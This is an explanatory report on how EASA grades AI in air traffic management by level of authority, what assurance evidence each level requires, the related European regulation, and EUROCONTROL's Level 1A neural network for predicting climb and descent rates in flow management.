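# Level 1 and Level 2 AI in air traffic management: from trajectory and fuel prediction to single-controller operations

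## How controllers share the work and how EASA grades AI

Air traffic management (ATM) is the group of services that keep aircraft safely apart and hold traffic within the capacity of airspace and runways. European law uses the term ATM/ANS for a wider group that also includes supporting services such as navigation aids and aeronautical information. Human controllers make the decisions, using radar positions, flight plans and warnings that computers supply. Developers are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of these systems predict things such as how fast an aircraft will climb or how much fuel it will burn. Others choose or send instructions for pilots.

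The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aviation safety in the EU, sorts AI systems into levels by how the system and its human user divide decisions and actions. Controllers already divide these decisions and actions among themselves, and knowing how they do so makes the levels easier to follow.

### Two controllers and one sector

Service providers divide airspace into sectors, each with side boundaries, a floor and a ceiling. A busy sector between airports normally has two controllers, who sit next to each other. The executive controller (also called the radar or tactical controller) talks to pilots on the sector's radio frequency and keeps aircraft separated. The planning controller mostly coordinates with other sectors, agreeing where and at what height each flight will enter and leave.

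Planning controllers also look further ahead. If two flights due in 15 minutes would arrive at the same level and cross paths, the planning controller can ask the neighbouring sector to deliver one of them higher, so the executive controller never has to deal with the conflict. The two controllers see the same traffic and can catch each other's mistakes. At quiet times, one person may do both jobs. In single-controller operations, as in a plan by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), one person would run a sector that normally has two controllers, and automation would take over part of the work.

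A separation minimum is the smallest permitted distance or time between two aircraft. In cruise airspace with radar coverage, it is usually 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) vertically. Around airports, controllers often use a horizontal minimum of 3 nautical miles. Aircraft need to meet only one of the two minima, so one may pass directly over another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. A loss of separation occurs when both distances fall below the minimum at the same time. Few such losses are near-collisions, but each reduces the margin for errors such as a late turn or a misheard call.

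The executive controller keeps aircraft separated by issuing clearances and instructions. A clearance authorises a flight to proceed under stated conditions, such as along a certain route and up to a certain flight level. Flight levels give height in hundreds of feet on a standard pressure setting, so flight level 350 is about 35,000 feet. The pilot reads the clearance back. The controller checks the readback for mistakes and enters the new value in the system, where the planning controller and the next sector can see it. Many centres can also send clearances as text over a data link.

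Sectors coordinate routine flights through standing agreements, for example that all arrivals for one airport cross the boundary at the same level. For anything else, the planning controller proposes a change to the neighbouring sector, which accepts it, refuses it or makes a counter-proposal. Near the boundary, the executive controller tells the pilot to call the next sector's frequency, and responsibility for the flight passes to that sector.

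Flow management regulates the number of flights, working hours ahead. Each sector has a capacity, often stated as the number of flights that may enter in an hour. When planned flights exceed it, flow managers can split the sector between more controllers, reroute some flights, or hold departures on the ground by giving them later take-off slots. In Europe, the Network Manager, a function of the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL, issues those slots. Tactical control, the executive controller's work, concerns particular aircraft over the next few minutes. A two-minute error in one flight's forecast is tolerable for a flow manager but not for an executive controller, because an aircraft at cruising speed covers about 15 nautical miles in that time, three times the separation minimum.

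### Who perceives, who decides, who acts

EASA describes its AI levels in detail in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). It started from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, which split the work that automation can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the action. At higher levels, the AI takes on later functions. From Level 2B upwards, the human also gives up some authority, by which EASA means the ability to decide without the other party's approval.

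The classification table in Issue 02 begins at Level 1. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, includes a Level 0 below it for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct user interaction or a link to decisions. Together, the two accounts give the following division of work.

| AI level | Who perceives and analyses | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override |
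|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional | AI, in the background | Human, with no link to the AI | Human | The AI makes no decision to override |
| 1A: augmentation | Human, with AI support | Human | Human | Human has full authority |
| 1B: assistance | Human, with AI support | Human, with AI support in choosing | Human | Human has full authority |
| 2A: cooperation | Human and AI | Human, or AI under the human's direction | AI, for the tasks allocated to it | Human can check every decision and intervene in every action; full authority |
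| 2B: collaboration | Human and AI, with a shared picture | Human and AI; the AI takes some decisions without prior approval | Human and AI, by a division that can change | Human can intervene in every action; partial authority |

At Level 3 the AI has full authority to decide and act. At Level 3A a person can override it only upon an alert and where safety or security requires it, and at Level 3B no person takes part in the operation. Issue 02 defines Level 3 but offers no guidance for it.

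The scheme is recent. EASA published its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) in May 2023. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper followed on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's agency slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper came out on 3 June 2026, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. It covers Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge). In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving towards requirements for individual domains.

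### One conflict at four levels

Suppose two airliners are cruising at flight level 350, each at a ground speed of 450 knots, on tracks that cross at a right angle. One is 60 nautical miles from the crossing point and the other is 64. Because their speeds are equal and their tracks are perpendicular, the closest distance between them will be the difference in their distances to the crossing divided by the square root of two, which is 4 divided by 1.41, or 2.8 nautical miles. They will reach it in a little over eight minutes, and because they are at the same level, someone has to intervene.

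At Level 1A, the AI predicts the two paths and marks the place where they come too close. EASA lists prediction as a 1A function, along with sorting and combining information for the user. The executive controller still has to judge whether the pair needs an instruction, think of one, and speak it.

At Level 1B the AI also offers solutions and ranks them. For example, it might rank a small turn that takes the second aircraft behind the other above a change of level. The controller chooses and gives the instruction. EASA counts a system as 1B even if it shows only some of the possible solutions, or a single suggestion that the user can accept or amend, such as a proposed radio frequency. The grade is the same in each case, although a single suggestion probably shapes the outcome more than a long list does, since the controller has less to compare it with.

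At Level 2A, the controller approves the turn and the AI sends it to the cockpit over the data link. EASA assigns the automatic execution of human decisions to this level. EASA also allows a 2A system to make decisions, as long as the division of tasks is fixed in advance and the user can monitor and override everything. In EASA's example, the AI decides to continue a landing at the height where the pilot must commit to it or abandon it, and the pilot can still go around.

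The line between 1B and 2A is less sharp than it appears in the table. Under one passage of Issue 02, the user carries out all actions at Level 1, but under another, some actions may be implemented automatically without affecting the grade. EASA also excludes tasks done by systems without machine learning from the grading. A developer could therefore argue that the product stays at 1B because the machine learning only ranks the turns and ordinary data-link software sends the approved one. However, EASA tells applicants to consider the high-level task as a whole and, if in doubt, to assume the higher level. For a tool that transmits an instruction as soon as the controller clicks on it, 2A seems the sounder reading. The controller no longer composes and speaks the clearance, and so loses one chance to notice that it is wrong.

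At Level 2B, the AI selects the turn and sends it without waiting for approval, while the controller supervises and can intervene. A program that resolves crossing conflicts automatically could still be 2A if the division of work is fixed and the controller can check each decision. Level 2B differs in that the human and the AI share a goal and a picture of the situation, and can redistribute tasks as they work. If a thunderstorm closes part of the sector, for example, the controller might take back the crossing pair and leave the AI with the flights that are only passing through.

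EASA calls the whole set of tasks that the human or the AI may receive the *allocation scheme*, which is fixed at both 2A and 2B. The *allocation pattern* is the set of tasks that the AI has at a given moment. Designers set the pattern in advance at 2A, while at 2B it changes during the work. At both levels, the human and the AI never hold the same task at the same time. In EASA's example of a shared descent, the AI manages speed with throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot handles attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. As EASA acknowledges, "shared situation awareness" is a convenient phrase, since the software represents the situation but is not aware of it.

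Every level up to 2B assumes that the controller can intervene in time. In the example, the controller has eight minutes, which is comfortable for someone who has followed the two flights from the boundary but less so for someone who handed them over and has been working on other traffic since. EASA says in its September 2026 paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, alerting, override and recovery among the things that make the human role workable. The level describes the authority that the design gives the controller, but only trials can establish whether the controller can exercise it at a busy moment.

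EASA grades a system by the highest level that its full capability reaches, and the grade stays the same throughout its life in service unless the design changes. For example, a product that ranks solutions during the day and sends them automatically only at night is classified as Level 2 at all times.

### Authority and severity

In ATM, a separate scale, the software assurance level (SWAL), accounts for how much harm a failure can do, which the AI level does not measure. The SWAL sets how rigorously developers must work according to how far the software can contribute to a hazard. EASA describes the AI level as a further dimension alongside criticality, and its September 2026 paper ties the assurance effort to both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. The European framework of objectives and proposed rules covers what is required for each combination.

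The crossing pair shows why one scale cannot substitute for the other. Suppose a slight wind error makes the Level 1A system estimate the second aircraft's ground speed at about 427 knots, 5 per cent below the true 450. The predicted closest distance then grows from 2.8 to 5.1 nautical miles, so the pair appears legally separated and the screen shows no conflict. The controller has full authority but receives no warning, and has no proposal to reject or action to stop. An experienced controller may spot the pair anyway, and conventional alerting software may detect it later. The effect of the error depends on those other layers and on how much the controller has come to rely on the prediction, because the AI's low level gives no protection by itself.

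A Level 2 program in flow management, for example, looks for take-off slots that have become free, gives them to delayed flights and notifies the airlines, while a flow manager watches and can cancel any change. Conventional software blocks every slot that would overload a sector. The program decides and acts, so it ranks above the trajectory predictor on EASA's scale, but its most likely failure is that some passengers wait longer than necessary. Without the conventional check, a bad decision could overload a sector, so the severity would rise but the AI level would not change. Similarly, a climb-rate forecast is Level 1A whether it is used to count the flights entering a sector or to decide whether two of them will miss each other, although an error could be more serious in the second case.

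### The SESAR automation levels

Readers of European ATM documents will meet another set of numbered levels. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's partnership for ATM research, coordinates the ATM Master Plan, a shared plan for modernising the European system. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, which forms part of it, names the human role at four levels of automation:

- **Level 1, enhanced decision-maker:** automation shows an overview of the feasible options, and the human makes all decisions.
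- **Level 2, director:** automation works out the best solution, and the human evaluates it, improves it where necessary and has the final say.
- **Level 3, supervisor:** the human decides which aircraft or tasks automation will handle, and can override it.
- **Level 4, safeguarder:** the system runs autonomously under human supervision, and suggests a return to Level 3 or lower when it risks leaving the conditions for which its designers built it.

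The roadmap includes a chart that pairs these levels with EASA's for cases where AI provides the automation, but the numbers do not match. SESAR's Level 3 supervisor resembles EASA's Level 2, since the human hands over tasks but can still override the AI, and the Level 4 safeguarder is close to EASA's 3A. The Level 2 director is harder to place because the role's description does not specify who carries out the solution. An AI that proposes an instruction for the controller to speak is at EASA's Level 1B, while one that transmits the instruction itself after approval is at 2A.

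Another difference is that SESAR's scale applies to any kind of automation, whereas EASA's applies only to systems that contain AI. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI. An operation's SESAR level can also change during the day. When a Level 4 system nears the limits of its permitted conditions and hands work back, the operation drops to Level 3, but the AI inside keeps the EASA grade of its highest capability.

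Level 0 causes the most confusion because EASA and SESAR use it differently. EASA's Level 0 is AI with no direct link to a user or a decision. SESAR uses the term for the general state of European ATM in 2030, when it expects machine learning to be supporting flow management and air traffic control. EASA would normally class such AI as at least Level 1. SESAR's roadmap then targets automation level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, level 4 by 2045. The wording of the director's role would allow Europe to meet the 2035 target with AI no higher than EASA's Level 1, and with no AI for the simpler tasks.

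## What the European framework asks at each level

After a developer grades its system, it still has to show that the system is safe enough for controllers to use. EASA's Issue 02 sets out the expected evidence as a list of objectives that the applicant should meet. The applicant is the organisation seeking approval, usually a manufacturer or an air navigation service provider. Issue 02 is non-binding guidance, but EASA offers it as a way to prepare approvals until rules exist, and is basing those rules on it.

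### Four building blocks

Issue 02 contains 130 objectives, counting the variants for different learning methods separately. EASA groups them into four building blocks: trustworthiness analysis (21 objectives), AI assurance (63), human factors (44) and safety risk mitigation (2).

In the trustworthiness analysis, the applicant lists the users and their expected skills, the tasks they will do with the AI, the conditions of use, and how the human and the AI will share the work. The applicant then grades the system, assesses its safety, looks for security threats specific to machine learning, such as tampering with the training data, and finally carries out an ethics assessment. For controllers, the most important parts of the ethics assessment are probably over-reliance and loss of skill. EASA asks applicants to ensure that the system carries no risk of creating over-reliance, which nobody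 could prove if the wording is taken literally. The objective on lost skills is more workable because the applicant has to assess the risk and reduce it through training.

AI assurance covers how the developer builds and tests the model, along with the explanations that engineers and investigators need. The human factors block covers the explanations controllers need while they work, and how the human and the AI cooperate, communicate and recover from errors.

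Safety risk mitigation adds protection against the risk that remains after the other work. EASA suggests monitoring the AI's output and falling back on a conventional system when the output is wrong, or letting the user switch the AI off. This can make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not for a weak safety assessment. The off switch suits Level 1 better than Level 2B, because a controller who turns off a faulty Level 1 prediction loses only a source of advice, while one who turns off a Level 2B system at a busy moment takes on all of its traffic at once.

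### Learning assurance step by step

Engineers assure conventional software largely by tracing requirements to code. They break a requirement, such as a warning when two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles of each other, into smaller requirements, write code for each, and check that the code meets it. A neural network has no separate code for each requirement, because training adjusts all its numerical weights together. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing standards such as DO-178, which covers aircraft software, are therefore insufficient, since development is now driven by data instead of requirements. EASA wants applicants to fill this gap with a set of activities called learning assurance.

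EASA first asks the applicant to pass the relevant system requirements down to the AI/ML constituent, the part of the system that contains the model. These requirements cover safety, security and function, as well as how the constituent will record data, monitor its own performance, and detect inputs unlike its training data.

The applicant next defines the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the constituent should work. For a model that predicts conflicts between cruising aircraft, the ODD might list aircraft types, flight levels, speeds and wind strengths. The applicant traces these parameters to the operating conditions of the whole system, which may be wider. If military jets also fly in the sector but the ODD excludes them, the controller or some other software has to handle them.

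The applicant then sets quality requirements for the data, collects data that matches the ODD, checks the labels and documents any preparation. Developers split the data into three separate sets: one to train the model, one to compare versions of it, and one kept for testing. With radar data, the sets can easily lose their independence because two positions of the same flight a few seconds apart are almost identical. A developer who divides positions at random puts near-copies of training examples into the test set, which makes the model look better than it is. Keeping each day's traffic in a single set reduces the problem.

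Before training, the applicant records the type of model, the learning algorithm, and the cost function, which is the measure of error that training reduces. The applicant also sets acceptable levels of bias and variance. Bias here is the error of a model too simple to follow the data, and variance is the model's sensitivity to the particular sample it learned from. Other objectives cover the reproducibility of the training and its generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model can be expected to perform on new data than on the data used to develop it.

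Showing that a model meets such limits can take many tests. If a model fails with probability *p* on each case, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* tests. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The tests also have to be independent and represent the whole ODD, so thousands of similar encounters on one busy route would not be enough. Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a project under the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, covered generalisation, data representativeness and robustness, which EASA calls central to making AI assurance practicable.

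After training, the applicant uses the test data to verify the model against its requirements. This includes checking that the model is stable, meaning that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output anywhere in the ODD, and that it is robust in adverse conditions, such as when radar data is missing or corrupted. The test results must also confirm that the generalisation bounds hold.

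Engineers often alter a trained model before it enters service. They may convert it to another software format, remove some of its weights (pruning), or store the weights with fewer digits (quantisation). EASA calls the version that runs in service the *inference model*, and asks the applicant to test its performance, stability and robustness again. The applicant also examines any differences between the computers used for training and those used for verification, then tests the model inside the complete constituent. A developer who buys a ready-made model must show that it suits the task and must deactivate its unused functions. Deactivating them would be difficult in a general-purpose language model, since nobody can list all its functions.

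In service, the system monitors whether inputs stay within the ODD and outputs within their performance limits, as well as the model's confidence. The applicant decides in advance which measurements would indicate that a design assumption no longer holds. The organisation using the system checks the recorded data and in-service events for gradual loss of performance as well as outright failures.

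### How the two scales set the workload

EASA adjusts the objectives to the AI level and the assurance level, which in ATM is the SWAL, ranging from 1 (most demanding) to 4 (least demanding). For each assurance level, EASA marks whether the applicant should satisfy an objective with independence (someone other than the developer checks the work), should satisfy it, or may choose whether to. A separate mark shows the lowest AI level at which the objective applies. The objective also applies at every higher level, so a Level 2B system gets no exemptions based on its AI level.

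Two examples, with assumed grades, are a Level 1A forecast of climb rates at SWAL 4, which flow managers use to count flights entering a sector, and a Level 2B digital co-controller at SWAL 2, which keeps some of the aircraft in a sector separated. The forecast's applicant can set aside every objective that starts at Level 1B or higher, and SWAL 4 makes some of the others optional. The co-controller's applicant cannot use the product's AI level to set aside any objectives, and has to satisfy more objectives than the forecast's applicant, some with independent checks.

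The objectives differ by AI level most clearly in the human factors block. It has ten objectives on explanations and 34 others, which divide by subject as follows.

| Subject | Objectives | For the Level 2B co-controller | For the Level 1A forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaming and task allocation | 9 | Support shared situation awareness; request cross-checks of decisions; propose alternatives and process a refusal; alert the controller to a poor decision; change the division of tasks | It makes no decisions and has no tasks to hand over |
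| Interaction style | 16 | Process speech or gestures; resolve misunderstandings; avoid interrupting other communication; adapt the form of interaction | The user reads a number or a graph |
| Error management | 5 | Reduce errors in design and in teamwork; tolerate them; help the user detect them | The main error is misreading or misusing the forecast |
| Failure management | 4 | Diagnose a failure; propose a solution; help carry it out; tell the user that logs exist | The user can ignore the forecast or use another source |

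Some of these objectives are relevant only at Level 2. A request to cross-check an AI decision makes sense only if the AI makes decisions, and Level 2B differs from 2A in that the division of tasks can change during work. Others depend on the design. Fourteen of the 16 interaction objectives apply only to systems that use speech or gestures, so a co-controller operated by mouse and keyboard would have to meet at most 20 of the 34. Adding natural speech would bring in nine more, such as noticing that the controller has misunderstood a message.

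The evidence required depends on the assurance level as well as the AI level. A Level 1A conflict detector at SWAL 2 would need far more evidence about its data, training and verification than the flow forecast, but would have little teamwork to demonstrate. A Level 2B program that reallocates take-off slots at SWAL 4 would have to demonstrate much of the teamwork, but its model would need less demanding assurance.

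### The cap on criticality

EASA would not currently accept the co-controller in this comparison, because Issue 02 is initially limited to applications whose AI/ML constituents contain no software at SWAL 1 or 2. EASA says it set this limit because it has little experience with the guidance and does not yet have an agreed way of showing compliance with some of the objectives that apply at the highest criticality.

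The cap is stricter for ATM than for aircraft. Aircraft design assurance levels run down from A, the most demanding, and EASA excludes levels A and B. Its tables place SWAL 2 in the same column as level C, which aircraft developers can still use.

The cap can still permit AI where a failure could be catastrophic, because the SWAL reflects how far the software can contribute to a hazard as well as how bad the worst outcome would be. A mid-air collision is catastrophic, but a wrong instruction from an AI does not lead to one if the controller, the conventional alerting software or the onboard collision-avoidance equipment catches the problem in time. A service provider could therefore argue that an AI that separates aircraft belongs at SWAL 3, within the cap. The argument would depend on how effective the other barriers are and whether they can fail together.

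EASA also does not allow the assurance level to be lowered for items inside the AI/ML constituent. A developer therefore could not justify lower levels for two models in the same constituent by arguing that they check each other. SWAL 3 would be harder to justify in single-controller operations than with the usual two controllers, because there is one fewer person who might notice an error.

### From guidance to rules

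NPA 2025-07, which EASA published in November 2025, is the first step towards making this guidance part of aviation regulation. It proposes detailed specifications (technical standards issued by EASA) and ways of complying with them. According to AVweb, the general standards in the proposal cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which corresponds to Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory affairs team of the training company CAE describes assurance expectations for both supervised learning, where the training examples include the correct answers, and unsupervised learning, where they do not.

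EASA told Halldale that the proposal limits the criticality of AI systems at first and does not permit them to learn during operations in certified environments. Developers would train a new version offline and introduce it as a controlled, documented change. The restriction follows from learning assurance, because the test results apply to one particular set of weights. If the weights changed during operations, the results would no longer apply to the model in use. But a fixed model can become outdated when airlines change their fleets or airspace designers move routes. Monitoring in service should detect the decline, but the model improves only when developers introduce the next approved version.

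The proposal is not yet in force. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a three-month consultation, which AVweb reports closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments or a further proposal that will fit the general framework into the rules for each aviation domain. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations it intends to amend. For ATM, these include the regulations on service providers, ground equipment and controller licensing, so the changes could affect controller training as well as the evidence required of manufacturers.

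EASA's proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, in which the human user may be at a remote location or not present at all. According to EASA (2026), it is the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

Proposed Issue 03 also covers reinforcement learning, which raises a different assurance problem from those in Issue 02. A program that learns to control traffic by trial and error in a simulator creates much of its own training data, because each instruction changes what the simulated aircraft do next. Assessors therefore have to examine the simulator and the scoring of outcomes as closely as they would recorded data. Such a program can still comply with the ban on learning in service if it stops learning before it enters service.

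### Approval routes for ATM equipment

AI evidence alone is not enough for an ATM system. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, a service provider must also assess any change to its *functional system*, meaning its people, procedures and equipment together. Providers of air traffic control carry out a safety assessment, and providers of other services, such as navigation aids, carry out a safety support assessment. EASA considers that the regulations already allow both Level 1 and Level 2 AI, but it expects to adapt the accepted methods for software assurance, for monitoring a change after its introduction, and for training the technical staff who maintain the equipment.

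Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 adds requirements for the equipment itself. In slides for EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06*, Garcia-Chico (2025) matched types of equipment to the regulation's three routes.

| Route | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | EASA certifies the equipment | Radios used by air traffic control; flight and surveillance data processing; time-based separation tools; safety nets; monitoring aids |
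| Declaration of design compliance | The design organisation declares compliance to EASA | Radars; instrument landing systems; ground communication infrastructure |
| Statement of compliance | The service provider, or a design organisation on its behalf, states compliance | Arrival and departure managers; local flow-management positions; stand-alone recording equipment |

The approval route depends on the equipment's purpose, not its AI level. A Level 1A conflict detector that controllers use to keep aircraft apart would need a certificate, while an arrival manager would need only a statement of compliance, even if it used a Level 2 AI to reorder the queue. The same climb-rate model could be approved by either route, depending on whether a manufacturer built it into a flow-management position or a separation tool.

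Under the guidance that EASA proposed in October 2025, equipment with several functions would follow the strictest route that applies to any of them. An arrival manager that also checked separation would need a certificate. However, Garcia-Chico also describes functions that a manufacturer may add outside the scope of a certificate if it shows that they do not interfere with the certified ones. A certified control system may therefore contain AI features that EASA has not examined. The service provider would have to cover those features in its own assessment of the change.

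### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act imposes requirements on high-risk AI, including rules on data quality, traceability and human oversight. In aviation, these requirements take effect mainly through aviation law. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, which defines EASA's tasks, and the EASA roadmap anticipated that future rules on airworthiness, ATM and unmanned aircraft would have to take the high-risk requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 therefore covers matters such as fairness and personal data as well as technical ones.

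In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended both laws and narrowed the definition of a safety component, on which the high-risk classification of some AI systems depends. According to its recitals, a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or automation does not qualify.

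A fuel predictor that airlines use to save money seems to fall outside that definition, while a conflict detector seems to fall within it. Climb-rate forecasts are harder to classify, because a supplier could sell the same model as an efficiency aid for flow managers or as part of a separation tool. The new definition gives weight to the supplier's stated purpose, but the SWAL and the need for a certificate depend on how the service provider uses the product. The supplier's description should therefore not by itself remove the aviation requirements.

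The amendment also softens the general duty on AI literacy. Companies that supply or use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about it, but must take measures to support the development of that knowledge. For air traffic control, EASA's guidance is more demanding, as organisations should adapt their training and user licences should take account of the particular features of AI.

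### The American approach

EASA classifies AI by its level of authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* instead distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. The FAA intends to work within existing safety requirements as far as it can, rely on industry standards, and gain experience with lower-risk uses first. It also cautions against treating AI as a person, whereas EASA has built Level 2 around human-AI teaming. Both agencies nevertheless favour starting in a similar way, with a model that no longer learns, used in a function of limited criticality. For a Level 2 product, EASA would probably need more evidence than the FAA about how the human and the AI share the work.

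### The objection to AI authority

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, objects to a basic feature of Level 2. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as "granting operational authority, even limited, to AI systems in safety-critical contexts". The ECA also considers a system unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace its decisions, and wants AI in air traffic control to meet the same standards as any other system.

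The ECA's principle divides Level 2A. Level 1 systems are acceptable under it, as are 2A systems that only carry out a controller's decisions. A 2A system that makes its own decisions is unacceptable, even if a person can override every one of them, and so is any 2B system.

EASA does not answer this point directly, but it says in the same article that low-risk uses can advance more quickly under its framework, while critical ones receive stronger oversight. It also points to the limit on criticality, the ban on learning in service, and explanations that help operators understand a system's limits and intervene. These measures reduce the chance that AI with authority will do harm, but they do not settle whether it should have that authority.

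The ECA makes a good argument that an override is useful only to someone who notices the problem in time. Its principle offers less protection against bad advice, since a controller with sole authority can still act on a wrong prediction. A strict ban would also rule out automatic reallocation of take-off slots unless that work fell outside the ECA's "safety-critical contexts", in which case the boundary of those contexts would matter as much as who decides.

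Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, also says in the article that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035. His account is hard to reconcile with some of what EASA has written. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that certification projects were already applying its first two concept papers, the second of which, then a draft, covered Level 2. In Issue 02, EASA judged that existing technology might be enough for Levels 1 and 2A, but that 2B would probably need further breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. A long wait is therefore more plausible for 2B, particularly for separating aircraft, than for a 2A system of low criticality.

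## Predicting climb and descent rates for flow management

EUROCONTROL has built a neural network for its work as Network Manager to predict how fast aircraft will climb and descend. The predictor is at AI Level 1A and SWAL 4, the low end of both scales. EASA includes it in Issue 02 as a worked example of an ATM application. The example follows the objectives of the first Concept Paper, from December 2021, so it covers less than an applicant would need to show under Issue 02.

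### From flight plan to trajectory

A four-dimensional (4D) trajectory gives a flight's position, height and time at each point along its route. The Network Manager first computes it when an airline files a valid flight plan. It recomputes the trajectory if the airline changes the route or delays the departure, if an airport updates the taxi time, or if radar shows the aircraft leaving its predicted path. Flow managers, airline dispatchers, control centres and towers use these trajectories. EASA roughly estimates that 300 million are computed on a normal day with 30,000 flights, or 10,000 per flight, because flow managers also run many simulations.

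Days before departure, when most flight plans do not yet exist, the Network Manager uses a tool called PREDICT. The doctoral thesis *Machine learning for aircraft trajectory prediction* explains that the tool assumes a flight will follow the trajectory that the same or a similar flight used recently.

Once there is a flight plan, it supplies the aircraft type, route, speed, cruising level and departure time. A program called Curtain then works out the climb. The conventional method takes climb rates from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), EUROCONTROL's database of aircraft performance. If the climb consists of *n* slices of airspace, where slice *i* is *hᵢ* feet thick and the aircraft climbs through it at *rᵢ* feet per minute, the climb lasts

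*T* = *h₁*/*r₁* + *h₂*/*r₂* + … + *hₙ*/*rₙ* minutes.

Multiplying the time in each slice by the ground speed gives the distance flown. The descent works the same way, with descent rates in place of climb rates.

Cruise is easier to predict than climb and descent because the flight plan states the level and speed. Climb and descent depend on factors that the plan usually leaves out. *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021), EUROCONTROL's safety case for the predictor, lists the aircraft's actual take-off mass, the airline's operating procedures, the controllers' instructions, and differences between forecast and actual weather. A full aircraft climbs more slowly than a half-empty one of the same type, but a static table that doesn't account for mass gives the same rate for both.

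### How a wrong climb rate changes a sector count

Suppose an airliner has to climb 10,000 feet, from flight level 250 to flight level 350. Its predicted climb rate is 2,000 feet per minute, but because the aircraft is heavy, it climbs at only 1,600. The climb takes 6.25 minutes instead of the predicted 5, so the aircraft reaches the top 1.25 minutes late. At a ground speed of 420 knots, or 7 nautical miles per minute, it levels off 8.75 nautical miles further along the route than predicted.

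Suppose the airspace divides into lower and upper sectors at flight level 325, and into western and eastern sectors 30 nautical miles from the start of the climb. In the forecast, the aircraft passes flight level 325 after 26 nautical miles, while still in the west. In reality, it has reached only about flight level 319 when it crosses into the east.

| Sector | Forecast | Actual flight |
|---|---|---|
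| Lower west | Starts here | Starts here |
| Upper west | Enters | Never enters |
| Lower east | Never enters | Enters |
| Upper east | Enters | Enters 24 seconds later than forecast |

The forecast counts the flight in the upper western sector, which it never enters, and leaves it out of the lower eastern sector, where a controller will have to handle it. The 24-second difference in the upper eastern sector can also move the flight from one hour's count to the next.

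Misplacing one flight in the forecast rarely matters, but if a sector's capacity is 40 entries per hour and the error raises the forecast to 41, a flow manager may hold an aircraft on the ground unnecessarily. Random errors across many flights partly cancel out, unlike errors with a common cause, such as airlines loading extra fuel on every flight to a large airport where they expect storms.

### What the network learns from

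EUROCONTROL took its data from almost every flight in the Network Manager's area between 1 January 2018 and 30 September 2020, and added weather forecasts from the UK Met Office. The last seven of those 33 months fell during the pandemic, when airlines flew much less than usual.

The archive holds points along each flight's path, so EUROCONTROL first had to calculate the climb rates that the network would learn to predict. If an aircraft was at level *F₁* at time *t₁* and at *F₂* at time *t₂*, linear interpolation gives the time at which it passed a level *F* in between:

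*t* = *t₁* + (*t₂* − *t₁*) × (*F* − *F₁*) / (*F₂* − *F₁*).

An aircraft at flight level 210 at 10:00 and flight level 230 at 10:01 would thus have passed flight level 220 at 10:00:30. Dividing the thickness of a slice by the time spent in it gives the climb rate. The results contained many rapid fluctuations, which EUROCONTROL treated as noise and reduced with a moving average over five values. The smoothing probably also removed some real changes in climb rate, such as short pauses in the climb.

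EUROCONTROL removed the cruise phase and "yo-yo" flights, which climb and descend several times. It also removed climb rates it considered physically unrealistic. EASA gives the cut-off as 1,000 feet per minute. This must be a mistake, because airliners routinely climb faster than that and this filter removed only about 0.1 per cent of 400 million samples.

About 370 million samples remained. EUROCONTROL set aside a random 5 per cent for the final test and 20 per cent of the rest for comparing versions of the model. EASA reports a test set of 25 million samples, although 5 per cent of 370 million is 18.5 million. Either number is ample if the samples are independent. But at 30,000 flights a day, the data contains roughly a dozen samples per flight, and EASA does not specify whether EUROCONTROL split the data by flight or by sample. Splitting by sample would leave near-copies of the training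 data in the test set.

The developers began with about 40 possible inputs and ranked them by permutation importance, which measures how much the error grows when the values of one input are shuffled among the samples. For climbs, the altitude of the slice mattered most. The climb rate from the existing calculation came second, with a little under half the effect. EASA lists ten inputs for the training:

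- the aircraft type, its registration and the airline
- the latitude and longitude of the departure and destination airports
- the day of the year
- the lower flight level of the slice
- the climb rate from the existing calculation

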